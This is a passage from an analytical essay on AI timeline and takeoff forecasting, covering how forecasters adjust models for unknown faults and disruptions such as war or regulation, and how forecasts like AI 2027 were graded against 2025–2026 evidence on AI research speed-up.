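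Halstead also adjusted the length of takeoff, measured here as the time from the automated coder to expert-level AI (AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks). Real AI research has many more steps than the model includes, and some of them must happen one after another. To allow for unknown sequential steps, Halstead gave each simulation run a 25% chance of having a minimum takeoff length of six months. A two-month takeoff therefore has a 25% chance of being extended to six months, while a two-year takeoff is unaffected.

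If 20% of runs are shorter than six months, the rule lengthens a quarter of them (5% of all runs) and leaves the other 15% below six months. If the affected runs originally lasted three months, the mean takeoff grows by only about five days.

Halstead capped long takeoffs by drawing a maximum length at random for each run, with equal chances of two years, five years, ten years and no limit. The cap accounts for AI speeding up chip design and production, which the model leaves out. A 20-year takeoff therefore has a one in four chance of staying at 20 years, and otherwise shortens to ten, five or two.

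The next table applies both rules to an invented set of runs.

| Length of takeoff | Share of runs before | Share of runs after |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 20% | 15% |
| Over 2 years | 60% | 45% |
| Over 5 years | 40% | 20% |
| Over 10 years | 20% | 5% |

In this example, the median falls from somewhere between two and five years to exactly two years. The cap has a much larger effect than the minimum, though it may still be weaker than Halstead's reasoning implies. Halstead thought that including the automation of chip research would make takeoffs of more than five years "quite unlikely", but the cap only halves their probability.

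The cap also doesn't depend on why a run is slow. If takeoff is slow because AI cannot learn from real-world experiments, the same weakness could keep it from improving chip factories. Drawing a two-year cap for such a run means assuming that hardware automation succeeds despite that weakness.

### Later coding, faster takeoff

Lifland also adjusted the model's takeoff forecast to be faster. He raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within a year of an automated coder from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. A summary in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives the median takeoff as five years in the model and two in his final view. Kokotajlo also shifted probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones, although he trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines.

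Lifland still thought that unknown faults in the model would, on balance, slow takeoff. He shortened his forecast of takeoff because the model also omitted specific things that would speed it up, and these seemed more important. After coding is automated, AI could help design and manufacture chips and then expand the wider economy, which would both provide more computing power. Companies with vast amounts of AI labour could also choose research that needs less computing power for experiments. These effects are much smaller before coding is automated, because AI is less capable and does less of the work, so it is consistent to forecast both a later start and a shorter takeoff.

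Automated hardware production is a stronger reason to doubt a ten-year takeoff than to expect a two-year one. Factories and power plants take time to build, and companies would need to make many robots before robots could do most of the work. Lifland acknowledges that hardware has longer lead times than software, but thinks automated production might have a substantial effect within a year. He raised the probability of takeoffs under three years, and more than three-quarters of that increase went to takeoffs lasting between one and three years, where this judgement matters most.

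Research that needs fewer experiments could have an effect sooner. But nobody has measured how much worthwhile research of this kind exists, and AI companies already have a reason to look for it when computing power is scarce.

### Keeping the dates consistent

Adjusting milestones separately can produce impossible combinations of dates. A reader of the August update noticed that Kokotajlo's final median was December 2028 for a superhuman AI researcher but November 2028 for expert-level AI. If the superhuman researcher comes first in every run, as it should in the model, its median cannot be later. Adjusting one date without the other could produce this discrepancy.

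Halstead largely avoided this by reweighting whole simulation runs to match the adjusted forecast for the automated coder. Runs in which coding was automated late received more weight, and each run kept its own takeoff. Slow progress before automated coding therefore still tends to go with slow progress afterwards, as it did in the original model. The cap could still move expert-level AI ahead of an intermediate milestone unless the forecaster moves that milestone too.

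In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave median dates about three years apart for the automated coder and expert-level AI, but said his median time between them was about 1.25 years. These forecasts are consistent, because the medians of skewed delays do not add up to the median of the total delay. Subtracting one date from the other therefore does not give his takeoff forecast.

### Counting the same worry twice

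Lifland had already included a residual gap of 5.5 months in the April 2025 model before he moved the final date for much the same reason. The gap is meant to cover unexpected difficulties in building the AI, and the final shift is meant to cover mistakes in the model. But a forecaster who simply feels that things take longer than expected may allow for the same delay twice.

Lifland described a clearer overlap in his reply to the commenter who had raised the problem of data. He said he allowed for the difficulty of creating long training tasks when he lengthened his final forecast, and also "to some extent" through the parameter for how quickly time-horizon doublings get easier. That parameter can change the automated coder's forecast arrival date by many years, so even a small allowance there could have a larger effect than the change to the final forecast.

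The overlap isn't necessarily an error, because a forecaster can split an allowance between the parameter and the final shift. To check the total, Lifland could rerun the model with the parameter he would have chosen if data were plentiful. The difference between that result and his final date would be his whole allowance for data.

Adjusting for Halstead's concern about alignment also risks counting the same delay twice. The uplift trend already reflects past problems with unreliable AI, so a further delay is justified only if the bottleneck gets worse in the future. Similarly, a minimum takeoff length should cover only steps that the model still omits. Retraining used to be a good example, but the model now includes it.

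### How large the shift should be

Leaving a model's output unadjusted is also a judgement, because it assumes that the model's errors cancel out. That assumption is hard to defend when the model's builders can list important things it leaves out. Adjusting the output in a separate final step also lets readers see the original result and decide whether they accept the change.

Forecasters often give little justification for the size of these adjustments. Four days after publishing the April 2025 forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic changed the upper end of Lifland's final 80% interval from 2050 to some time after 2050. The December 2025 adjustment added a year and a half for unknown faults and data together, with no calculation to justify that figure over six months or four years. Halstead's 25% chance and six-month minimum are easier to reproduce, but their precision does not make them better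 supported.

New evidence can soon outweigh such a shift. The AI Futures Project's spring 2026 update gave Lifland's December median as early 2032, slightly earlier than the original post had, and moved it to mid-2030. Faster growth in time horizons was a major reason. Within about three months, changes to the model's inputs had moved his date earlier by about as much as his final adjustment had moved it later. The adjustment may still have been justified, because a model with better inputs could still have unknown faults. But a shift of a year or two is small given how quickly the forecasters' view of the known evidence can change.

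## Wars, laws and other disruptions: multiplying them in or assuming them away

A war over Taiwan could delay AI even if a forecaster's model had no faults. Forecasters can estimate the probability of each such disruption and multiply it into their forecast, or they can publish a date that assumes none will happen.

### Ten factors and 0.4%

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the chance of avoiding disruptions such as wars and laws into their forecast. They wrote for a contest in which Open Philanthropy asked how likely it was that, by 2043, AI could do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. The judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this milestone transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence) and put its chance at 0.4%.

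This milestone is much harder to reach than an automated coder. AI has to do most human work for less than $25 an hour, using robot bodies where necessary, and companies must already have deployed it on a huge scale. An AI as intelligent as people but too expensive to replace them would not count.

The estimate is the product of ten probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it. The table gives separate subtotals for the five technical factors and the five possible derailments. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also made a version for 2100.

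| Factor | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI can learn tasks faster than people do | 40% | Not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| **Technical factors together** | **1.06%** | **57%** |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% |
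| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by economic depression | 95% | 98% |
| **Derailment factors together** | **38%** | **72%** |
| **All ten** | **0.40%** | **41%** |

The derailment factors reduce the estimate for 2043 from 1.06% to 0.40%. They make little difference to the conclusion, since the estimate would be about 1% even with no chance of wars, pandemics or new laws. But they would matter a great deal to someone who was sure the technology would be ready in time, because together they imply a 62% chance that AI would still miss the deadline.

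### Where the derailment figures came from

War has the most evidence behind it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite a group of six expert forecasters who gave a 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan within five years. The forecast covered any conflict with at least 100 deaths, including fighting well short of an invasion. At a constant yearly risk, the chance becomes 36% over 15 years. They also considered forecasts of world war, and thought that a country close to building AGI might provoke its rivals to attack. They settled on a 40% chance of a severe war and a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past the deadline. Multiplying the two gives the 30% risk in the table.

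They treated depressions the same way. By their count, one US depression in about 200 years had clearly slowed technology, that of the 1930s, when patent applications fell by more than 40%. That suggests a 10% chance of another in 20 years, and they assumed half of such depressions would delay AI past the deadline.

For pandemics, they started from research suggesting a 1% yearly risk of one like the 1918 influenza, or 18% over 20 years. They cut this to a 5% chance of derailment, because better technology would help people respond and some pandemics would come too late to matter. They added another 5% for engineered pandemics.

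The other two figures are guesses with no calculation behind them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 30% chance that people would stall AI through regulation or other deliberate choices. That figure affects the result as much as the one for war. They gave a 10% chance that early AGI systems would stall it, perhaps by warning people that going further was too dangerous.

All five probabilities depend on the deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that if transformative AGI arrived by 2043, it would probably arrive in the last five years, so a delay of a few years could push it past the deadline. They advised readers who expected it within five or ten years to lower their estimates of the derailment risks substantially. If the combined risk is spread evenly over 20 years, it comes to just under 5% a year, which leaves a 78% chance of avoiding derailment for five years and a 61% chance for ten.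 A delay would also matter less to someone who expects the technology in 2030, because a five-year interruption would still leave eight years before the deadline.

The version for 2100 shows the same effect. The combined risk of derailment falls from 62% to 28%, even though wars and depressions have more time to happen, because only a disruption that stopped AI for many decades would change the outcome by 2100.

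### Does a long chain force a low answer?

Even if each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, multiplying the probabilities gives only a 35% chance that all ten succeed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged this and discussed a famous failure of the method. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by listing six stages and giving him a 50% chance of surviving each. But a candidate who had already survived five stages would probably have had a better than even chance at the sixth.

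They argued that their own chain avoided this mistake because each probability assumed success at the earlier steps. For example, they gave the expansion of chip production a much higher chance than they would have in a world without rapid progress towards AGI. They also pointed to their 41% estimate for 2100 as evidence that the method could produce high numbers. That answers the charge that multiplying the steps together always gives a low result, but it does not show that the probabilities for 2043 are right.

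In the online discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that the case required too many separate successes. Excellent algorithms can make up for expensive hardware, for example. Christiano compared the method to giving the sum of five random quantities a one in 32 chance of being above average, because each quantity has an even chance of being above its own average. The correct chance is one in two. He later accepted that the cost factor allowed for algorithms far more efficient than the brain, but was unsure what the earlier factors were meant to add.

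Sanders replied that the comparison would be fair only if the probabilities were unconditional. This is arithmetically correct, because multiplying conditional probabilities gives the right answer however strongly the steps are correlated. But conditional probabilities are hard to estimate. To judge the risk from war, a forecaster has to imagine a world that has already built enormous numbers of chips, robots and power plants, and can easily keep thinking about the present world instead.

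Another commenter found a likely example. Most of the war estimate came from Taiwan, but if chip production had grown as much as the fifth factor requires, Taiwan would probably be less important. Sanders agreed that the war estimate might be too high for this reason. But removing the risk of war entirely would raise the final answer only from 0.40% to 0.57%.

The disruptions may also be correlated. A severe war could cause a depression, so a world that has avoided war should have a lower risk of depression, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based the depression figure on history as a whole. In the extreme case, where the smaller risks occur only in futures already derailed by a single larger one, the chance of avoiding all five is 70% instead of 38%, and the final answer would still be only 0.74%.

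A more damaging objection is that the list leaves out events that would speed AI up. The same commenter suggested three: an international race to build AGI, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive early AGI, and an economic boom that pours money into AI. If each had a 5% chance of putting the world back on schedule, the total probability would rise from 0.4% to about 14%, and even at 1% each it would be about 3%. Sanders called it very reasonable to include such events.

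The commenter acknowledged that delaying a project that is barely on time is much easier than rescuing one that is decades late. But an estimate below 1% requires the chance of a rescue to be tiny, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not estimate that chance separately. They thought early AGI was unlikely to accelerate progress, though, because steam engines, electricity and computers all took decades to have their full effect.

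### Forecasts that leave disruption out

The main chart in Lifland and Jurkovic's April 2025 forecast left out catastrophes, deliberate slowdowns and supply disruptions, but the final forecasts in the same document allowed for some outside influences.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project said it had not been clear about whether its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns. Its supplementary material implied that they did, but the forecasters had not thought much about the question, and some had explicitly assumed that there would be no such slowdowns. The project decided that all its forecasts would now assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, which it considered more informative than trying to allow for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown.

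The change makes older and newer dates harder to compare. Lifland shifted his date in April 2025 partly to allow for geopolitics and the economy, but he didn't say how much of the shift was due to them. If he later stopped allowing for them, his date could have moved earlier without any change in his view of the technology.

### How to read a conditional date

A forecast date that assumes no disruptions is useful to someone deciding whether to slow AI down. A government considering a law, for example, needs to know what would happen without it. If a forecast already includes a 30% chance of the law passing, the government can't tell from it what to expect either with or without the law.

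But to get the probability that AI will arrive by a certain year, a reader has to reduce a conditional forecast to allow for disruptions. Halstead's final forecast gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. If a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that some disruption would delay a coder that would otherwise have arrived by then, the reader's own probability is 0.8 × 60%, or 48%. For January 2035, Halstead gave 80%. A disruption would have to last longer to delay the coder past that date, so the reader might allow only 10% for it and arrive at 72%.

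Readers have to estimate for themselves how likely a disruption is and how long it would last. The condition excludes only things that slow progress, so allowing for them can only make the forecast later. How much later depends on judgements about politics and war that the AI Futures Project has chosen not to make.

It is also unclear exactly what the condition excludes. The project gave government intervention as its example. A company that held back a model for safety reasons would presumably also be moving more slowly than is technically feasible. Slowdowns in investment are harder to classify. The AI Futures Model already includes slower growth in computing power as spending becomes harder to increase, so an ordinary slowdown is part of the forecast, but a financial crash might not be. If a crash happened and the forecast date passed without an automated coder, people could disagree about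 whether the forecast had failed or its condition had not been met.

### FutureSearch's 22 months

FutureSearch left disruption out of its model but allowed for it afterwards. According to Schwarz, its median date for a superhuman coder was January 2032 in the model and November 2033 in the final forecast. He describes the shift as about one year, although the dates are 22 months apart. Rounding may explain the discrepancy, because the table FutureSearch published with the AI 2027 forecasters shows only the years 2032 and 2033.

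Schwarz gives three main reasons for the shift. First, governments might intervene more, or a crisis such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan might interrupt progress. Second, AI companies might stumble, for example if OpenAI lost a lawsuit over its for-profit business. Third, companies might not make superhuman coders their top priority. Unlike the other two, this would slow progress steadily instead of interrupting it.

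FutureSearch attached no probabilities to these reasons, but the size of the shift gives a rough idea of their combined effect. Suppose the time until a superhuman coder in its model is lognormal, measured from April 2025, with a 10th percentile in 2026. About 56% to 59% of simulation runs would then produce a superhuman coder by November 2033. To lower that share to 50%, disruptions would have to make 10% to 15% of those runs miss the date.

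Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's derailment risk, spread evenly over time, would be about 34% for the same eight and a half years. The comparison is loose because they were forecasting a different milestone, but FutureSearch seems to have made a much smaller allowance for disruption, even though its list also covers problems inside the companies. Even a shift of nearly two years can correspond to a fairly low probability of serious trouble.

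### Modelling a chip shortage

Forecasters can also put a disruption into the model by changing one of its inputs. A war over Taiwan suits this method because it would cut off the supply of new chips while leaving most existing data centres running. According to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, the Taiwanese company TSMC made all of the most advanced AI chips in 2023. They expected moving production elsewhere to take years, because other factories would have no spare capacity and engineers would have to adapt each chip design to a new manufacturing process.

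As an invented example, suppose AI has a time horizon of one working day (8 hours) and the horizon doubles every four months, with half of the progress coming from growth in computing power and half from better software. Without a disruption, the horizon reaches one working month (160 hours) after 17 months and one working year (2,000 hours) after 32 months. The next table shows how long two disruptions would delay each milestone, ignoring any change in how much AI helps researchers.

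| Disruption | Milestone | Delay if software progress slows equally | Delay if software progress is unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power halves for good | One-month tasks | 17 months | 6 months |
| Growth in computing power halves for good | One-year tasks | 32 months | 11 months |
| Computing power stops growing for three years | One-month tasks | 36 months | 17 months |
| Computing power stops growing for three years | One-year tasks | 36 months | 18 months |

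Growth here is halved on a logarithmic scale, so computing power that had grown 2.6-fold a year would grow about 1.6-fold. Unlike a permanent slowdown, a three-year halt delays both milestones by about the same amount, because progress returns to its old pace afterwards.

The delay also depends a lot on whether software can keep improving without more chips for experiments. The column that assumes software progress slows as much as growth in computing power is probably too pessimistic when that growth stops, since researchers would still have all their existing chips. The other column is probably too optimistic, because some improvements need larger experiments than those chips allow. The same three-year halt could therefore delay AI's ability to do one-month tasks by about a year and a half to three years.

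In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began simulating the leading AI's training run in its model. It said the change would also let it predict the effects of policies that slow AI by reducing the computing power available for development. Running the model with and without such a policy would give an estimate of the delay, even if nobody knew how likely governments were to adopt it.

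## Checking the allowances against events

Forecasters can check an allowance for delay only indirectly, because they can observe only the progress that the delay was supposed to slow. They can grade dated predictions after their dates pass, or run a model backwards to see whether it reproduces the past, as titotal did with AI 2027's speed-up rule. They can also change one input at a time to see how far the forecast date moves, compare their estimates with other people's, and look at how earlier forecasts went wrong.

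AI 2027 is well suited to grading because its authors filled it with numbers attached to dates.

### Grading AI 2027

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It gave a pace to each measurable prediction, including those about computing power, benchmark scores, revenue and the effect of AI on research speed. A pace of 100% means that events kept to the schedule, and 50% means that they took twice as long. The overall pace was about 65%.

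The forecasters convert a pace into a date by dividing the scenario's remaining time by that pace. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months between AI 2027's publication in April 2025 and its automated coder become about 32, which puts the automated coder in December 2027. Superintelligence moves from around the end of 2027 to mid-2029.

The AI Futures Project also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years. Allowing for this with its own model moved its takeoff forecast to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The grading covers only slippage that has already happened, so it doesn't replace a model of future delays.

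The calculation also assumes that the delay keeps growing. At 65% of the planned pace, progress by the end of 2025 was about three months behind schedule. The automated coder would still be about three months late if the cause was a one-off mistake about where AI stood in April 2025, but eleven months late if everything takes longer than the scenario assumed.

The 65% average depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so a simple average largely reflects data centre construction. The forecasters preferred to average within each category first. The table applies each figure to the same 21 months.

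| Grading | Pace | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 predictions, by category, low figure | 58% | April 2028 |
| 2025 predictions, overall figure | 65% | December 2027 |
| 2025 predictions, mean of all 15 | 75% | August 2027 |
| 2025 predictions, median of all 15 | 84% | May 2027 |
| August 2026 grading, low end | 70% | October 2027 |
| August 2026 grading, high end | 90% | March 2027 |

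By August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace of progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. Part of the improvement was real. For example, the leading companies' revenue had scored about 80% in the first grading and later overtook the scenario. But the forecasters had also changed the list of predictions. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and began grading AI's effect on research separately for public and internal models.

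The forecasters' worst prediction in August was of how much the public would care about AI, as measured by a survey. Readers pointed out that public indifference doesn't slow AI progress, and one of the forecasters agreed that they should perhaps have left the measure out. Leaving it out would have raised the average and brought the date forward without any new information about AI.

### The score for research speed-up

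AI's effect on research speed scored only about 17% in the first grading. This measure is the most informative about the feedback loop that drives the takeoff. If the score is taken as the pace of progress relative to the forecast, the automated coder would not arrive until 2035.

Much of the shortfall arose because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in April 2025, the starting point. Suppose a scenario has AI making research 10% faster at the start and 20% faster a year later, but the real speedup starts at 5% and doubles to 10%. The speedup has doubled as predicted, but it has only reached the scenario's starting value, so its pace is zero. A score like this is good evidence that the forecasters overestimated how much early AI helped, but it doesn't tell us much about how quickly the help will grow.

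About nine months after that first grading, the speedup from AI was ahead of the scenario's schedule. Lifland and colleagues estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up overall progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario reaches five months later. An allowance for weak early help from AI that fitted the 2025 data would have been badly wrong by late 2026.

### Forecasts that moved both ways

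During 2025, the AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates later, and in spring 2026 they moved them earlier. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, describes a similar swing among experts more widely, who were sceptical of short timelines in 2025 but in early 2026 suddenly began predicting that an intelligence explosion was imminent.

In its spring update, the AI Futures Project attributed the change in its forecasts mainly to faster progress in coding. Kokotajlo had estimated that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months and now chose 4, while Lifland chose 4.5. Over eight doublings, this shortens Kokotajlo's forecast by a year and Lifland's by eight months. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he requires of an automated coder from three years to one, which removes about 1.6 doublings, or another six months at his new pace. Both forecasters also gave some weight to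 sales. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

Even the faster estimates proved too slow. In November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with public models reaching time horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks. At that rate time horizons grow tenfold a year, compared with about 4.5-fold at a doubling time of 5.5 months. The AI Futures Project had moved its date later in December 2025, partly because 80% time horizons were growing more slowly than AI 2027 had predicted, but the trend was faster than the estimates that replaced that scenario.

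Single measurements are too noisy to settle much. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon had an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). That range spans nearly four doublings, or about 15 months of progress at Kokotajlo's pace. METR (2026) also found a mistake in its statistical method that had inflated recent models' 50% time horizons, and correcting it cut some of them by 20%. A cut of that size equals only about five weeks of progress, but METR warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices of statistical method because AI had mastered most of its tasks.

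The largest revision came on November 10. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In the November update, all the signatories expected one in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

This was a very large move for Lifland. His median for the automated coder had been mid-2030 in the spring and had barely changed by August. A superhuman AI researcher should not arrive before an automated coder, so his date for the coder must have moved earlier by at least two and a half years, more than the year and a half he had added in December for unknown faults and scarce data.

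Comparing forecasters gives limited information about particular delays. Kokotajlo and Lifland differ on several inputs, but a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog tentatively described their biggest remaining difference before coding is automated as "a pure vibes-level difference". Kokotajlo felt that extrapolating the progress of coding agents led to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland felt it would take longer, but neither had identified an obstacle that the other denied.

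### The speed-up at Anthropic

The November revision was based mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which relies mostly on tests with clear goals and checkable answers. The company's models had been gaining about 15 points a year. From October 2025 they gained about 29 a year, 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

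That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR repeated the calculation with other assumptions about how hard the tests were and got results from 1.1 to 2.9. AI's share of the extra speed, about 80%, was a guess. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast, the figure Lifland and colleagues used. Starting from 1.1 instead gives 1.08, which is below the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for that year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

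METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It also saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms would prevent further progress within 12 months. This is the most direct evidence so far against a large near-term bottleneck. However, METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and the public report omits most of the key evidence. Mother Jones reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, agreed with many of the conclusions but told readers it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

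Other evidence from inside the company supports the same conclusion but doesn't establish the size of the effect. Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. If the code was as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed with the assumptions.

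Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, double the figure staff had reported for an earlier model a few months before. But when METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the general difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

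Even a real 12-fold gain would be hard to reconcile with a strong compute bottleneck. In Kwa's simpler timelines model, with values from the middle of his ranges, 12 times as much research labour speeds up software progress by a factor of about 1.7. Overall progress speeds up by a factor of only about 1.4, because it also depends on growth in computing power, which AI does not yet accelerate. To reach 1.7 overall, AI would have to multiply labour about 35-fold. So either extra labour speeds up progress more than the model assumes, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR guessed.

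The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano favour an explanation closer to the second. They found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to account for much of the acceleration, though they did not settle how much AI contributed. Anthropic's earlier acceleration may also have come partly from catching up with its rivals.

Google's evidence is mixed. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, collects more optimistic statements by Google's leaders from the same month. Sergey Brin, a co-founder, described the company as "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors), and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told investors that AI was already speeding up training. In November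 Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, called AI's contribution a major factor in recent gains. The executives gave no measurement comparable to METR's. If Google had seen little acceleration by October, a forecast based on Anthropic alone describes the fastest company rather than the whole field.

### Filtering the model

To include METR's result in their forecast, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulation runs in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months was slower than the rise in most of the runs they had kept.

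Filtering a model's runs to match a measurement is a sensible way to update the model, but it treats an uncertain measurement as exact. In Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4% of runs had a speed-up that large. Suppose, to simplify, that AI's true speed-up is 1.7 in 4% of runs and 1.2 in the rest. Suppose also that an investigation would find 1.7 half the time if the true speed-up were 1.7, and a tenth of the time if it were 1.2. After a finding of 1.7, the fast runs should get about 17% of the weight, but filtering gives them all of it.

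The forecasters also based their new dates on extrapolations. Extending the recent trend in research taste, without further acceleration, gave a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much research AI had automated gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of uplift gave mid-2028. These methods draw heavily on Anthropic's data, and two of them on the company's own judgement of how useful its AI is. TheZvi still considered a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat less likely than not.

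### Was the feedback gap real?

FutureSearch expected AI to need 18 months, at the 2024 pace, to learn to work without constant feedback, and Lifland expected six. Evidence from 2026 shows that AI does much better when it can check its own work.

The clearest case comes from Greenblatt, who described his experiments that spring in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He thought the best public models had a 50% time horizon of somewhere between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected this horizon to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now seemed about 20 times as long, and more than 100 times was plausible.

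AI does so well on these tasks because it can write tests and keep changing its program until they pass. Bad decisions along the way rarely matter because later tests reveal them. Greenblatt had underestimated how much this helps while the AI is working. He had thought mainly of training, where checkable answers let a company reward the right behaviour. He found that the gap in performance between tasks AI can check itself and tasks only its trainers can check is much larger than the gap between tasks only its trainers can check and tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

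A 20-fold difference is 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months of progress at four months per doubling. The fourfold difference Greenblatt had expected would be eight months. He also estimated that time horizons on typical tasks inside AI companies were a further two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. These estimates support FutureSearch's longer gap, but only loosely, because METR's tasks also allow some checking, the AI 2027 milestones require 80% reliability, and Greenblatt thought that time horizons at high reliability were only hours or days even for the easy-to-check tasks.

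In his own trials, AI completed what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work on two huge programming projects. But on a problem in AI research, where the existing solution was already good, it made a few days to a little over a week of progress. It was poor at finding ideas and choosing between them, and spent most of its time on small adjustments.

Greenblatt nevertheless moved his forecast earlier, raising his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. He reasoned that AI that is strong at programming could still speed up research, and he had seen time horizons on one kind of task accelerate sooner than he expected. He also thought that AI's taste and judgement were improving substantially more slowly than its general skill at tasks.

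Later tests found the same weakness. METR added open-ended tasks to its November measurements. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. That month Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warned that the speed-up might not extend to work that is hard to check.

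Data from real research tasks is less one-sided. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

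Naam used this data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that forecasters are badly overestimating AI. He calculated that agents were 80% reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extending METR's trend with scores on the capabilities index gives figures 33 and 41 times as long. He calculated that AI 2027's figure was more than 100 times too high.

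Some of this difference arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. If that accounts for a factor of ten, the 33-fold gap at OpenAI shrinks to 3.3-fold, which is close to Greenblatt's estimate and less than two doublings. Even the full 33-fold gap is only five doublings, which take about 18 months at METR's latest pace. But the delay would be 18 months only if AI improves as quickly at real work as it does at METR's tasks, and Naam found that OpenAI's real-world time horizon had grown much more slowly between June and October.

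The feedback gap therefore seems to be real, and Lifland's estimate of six months to cross it is probably too low. AI has nevertheless sped up research. METR's interviewees said that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting people and little from AI working alone. People can supply the judgement and let the AI do the parts that are easy to check. In the AI 2027 timelines model, AI's help depends on the fraction of the gaps it has crossed, but events suggest that AI can become very helpful before it crosses this one.

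### An earlier forecast with one bad number

The most influential AI forecast before the current generation of forecasts was Bio Anchors, published by Ajeya Cotra in 2020. It compared the computation needed to train human-level AI with biological quantities such as the computing power of the brain, and estimated when someone could afford that much computation. Davidson's 2023 model built on it and moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, a date that already looks late.

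In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander traced the error mostly to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She had predicted spending and the price of computing power well, but she assumed that algorithms became about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year gives a 3.7-fold improvement and 200% a year gives a 243-fold one, so she underestimated the gain by a factor of about 65.

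The 30% came mainly from a paper on how quickly software had improved at one old image-recognition task. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for that task, while the most advanced AI could still improve a lot. Cotra knew this was her least certain number, and she rounded it down where others might have rounded up. Several smaller errors were in the same direction.

Bio Anchors was too slow because its author was cautious about a quantity that she had correctly listed, so an extra allowance for unknown difficulties would have made the forecast worse. The case also weakens the common argument that forecasts should include long delays because forecasters usually forget obstacles.

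### Right dates from wrong parts

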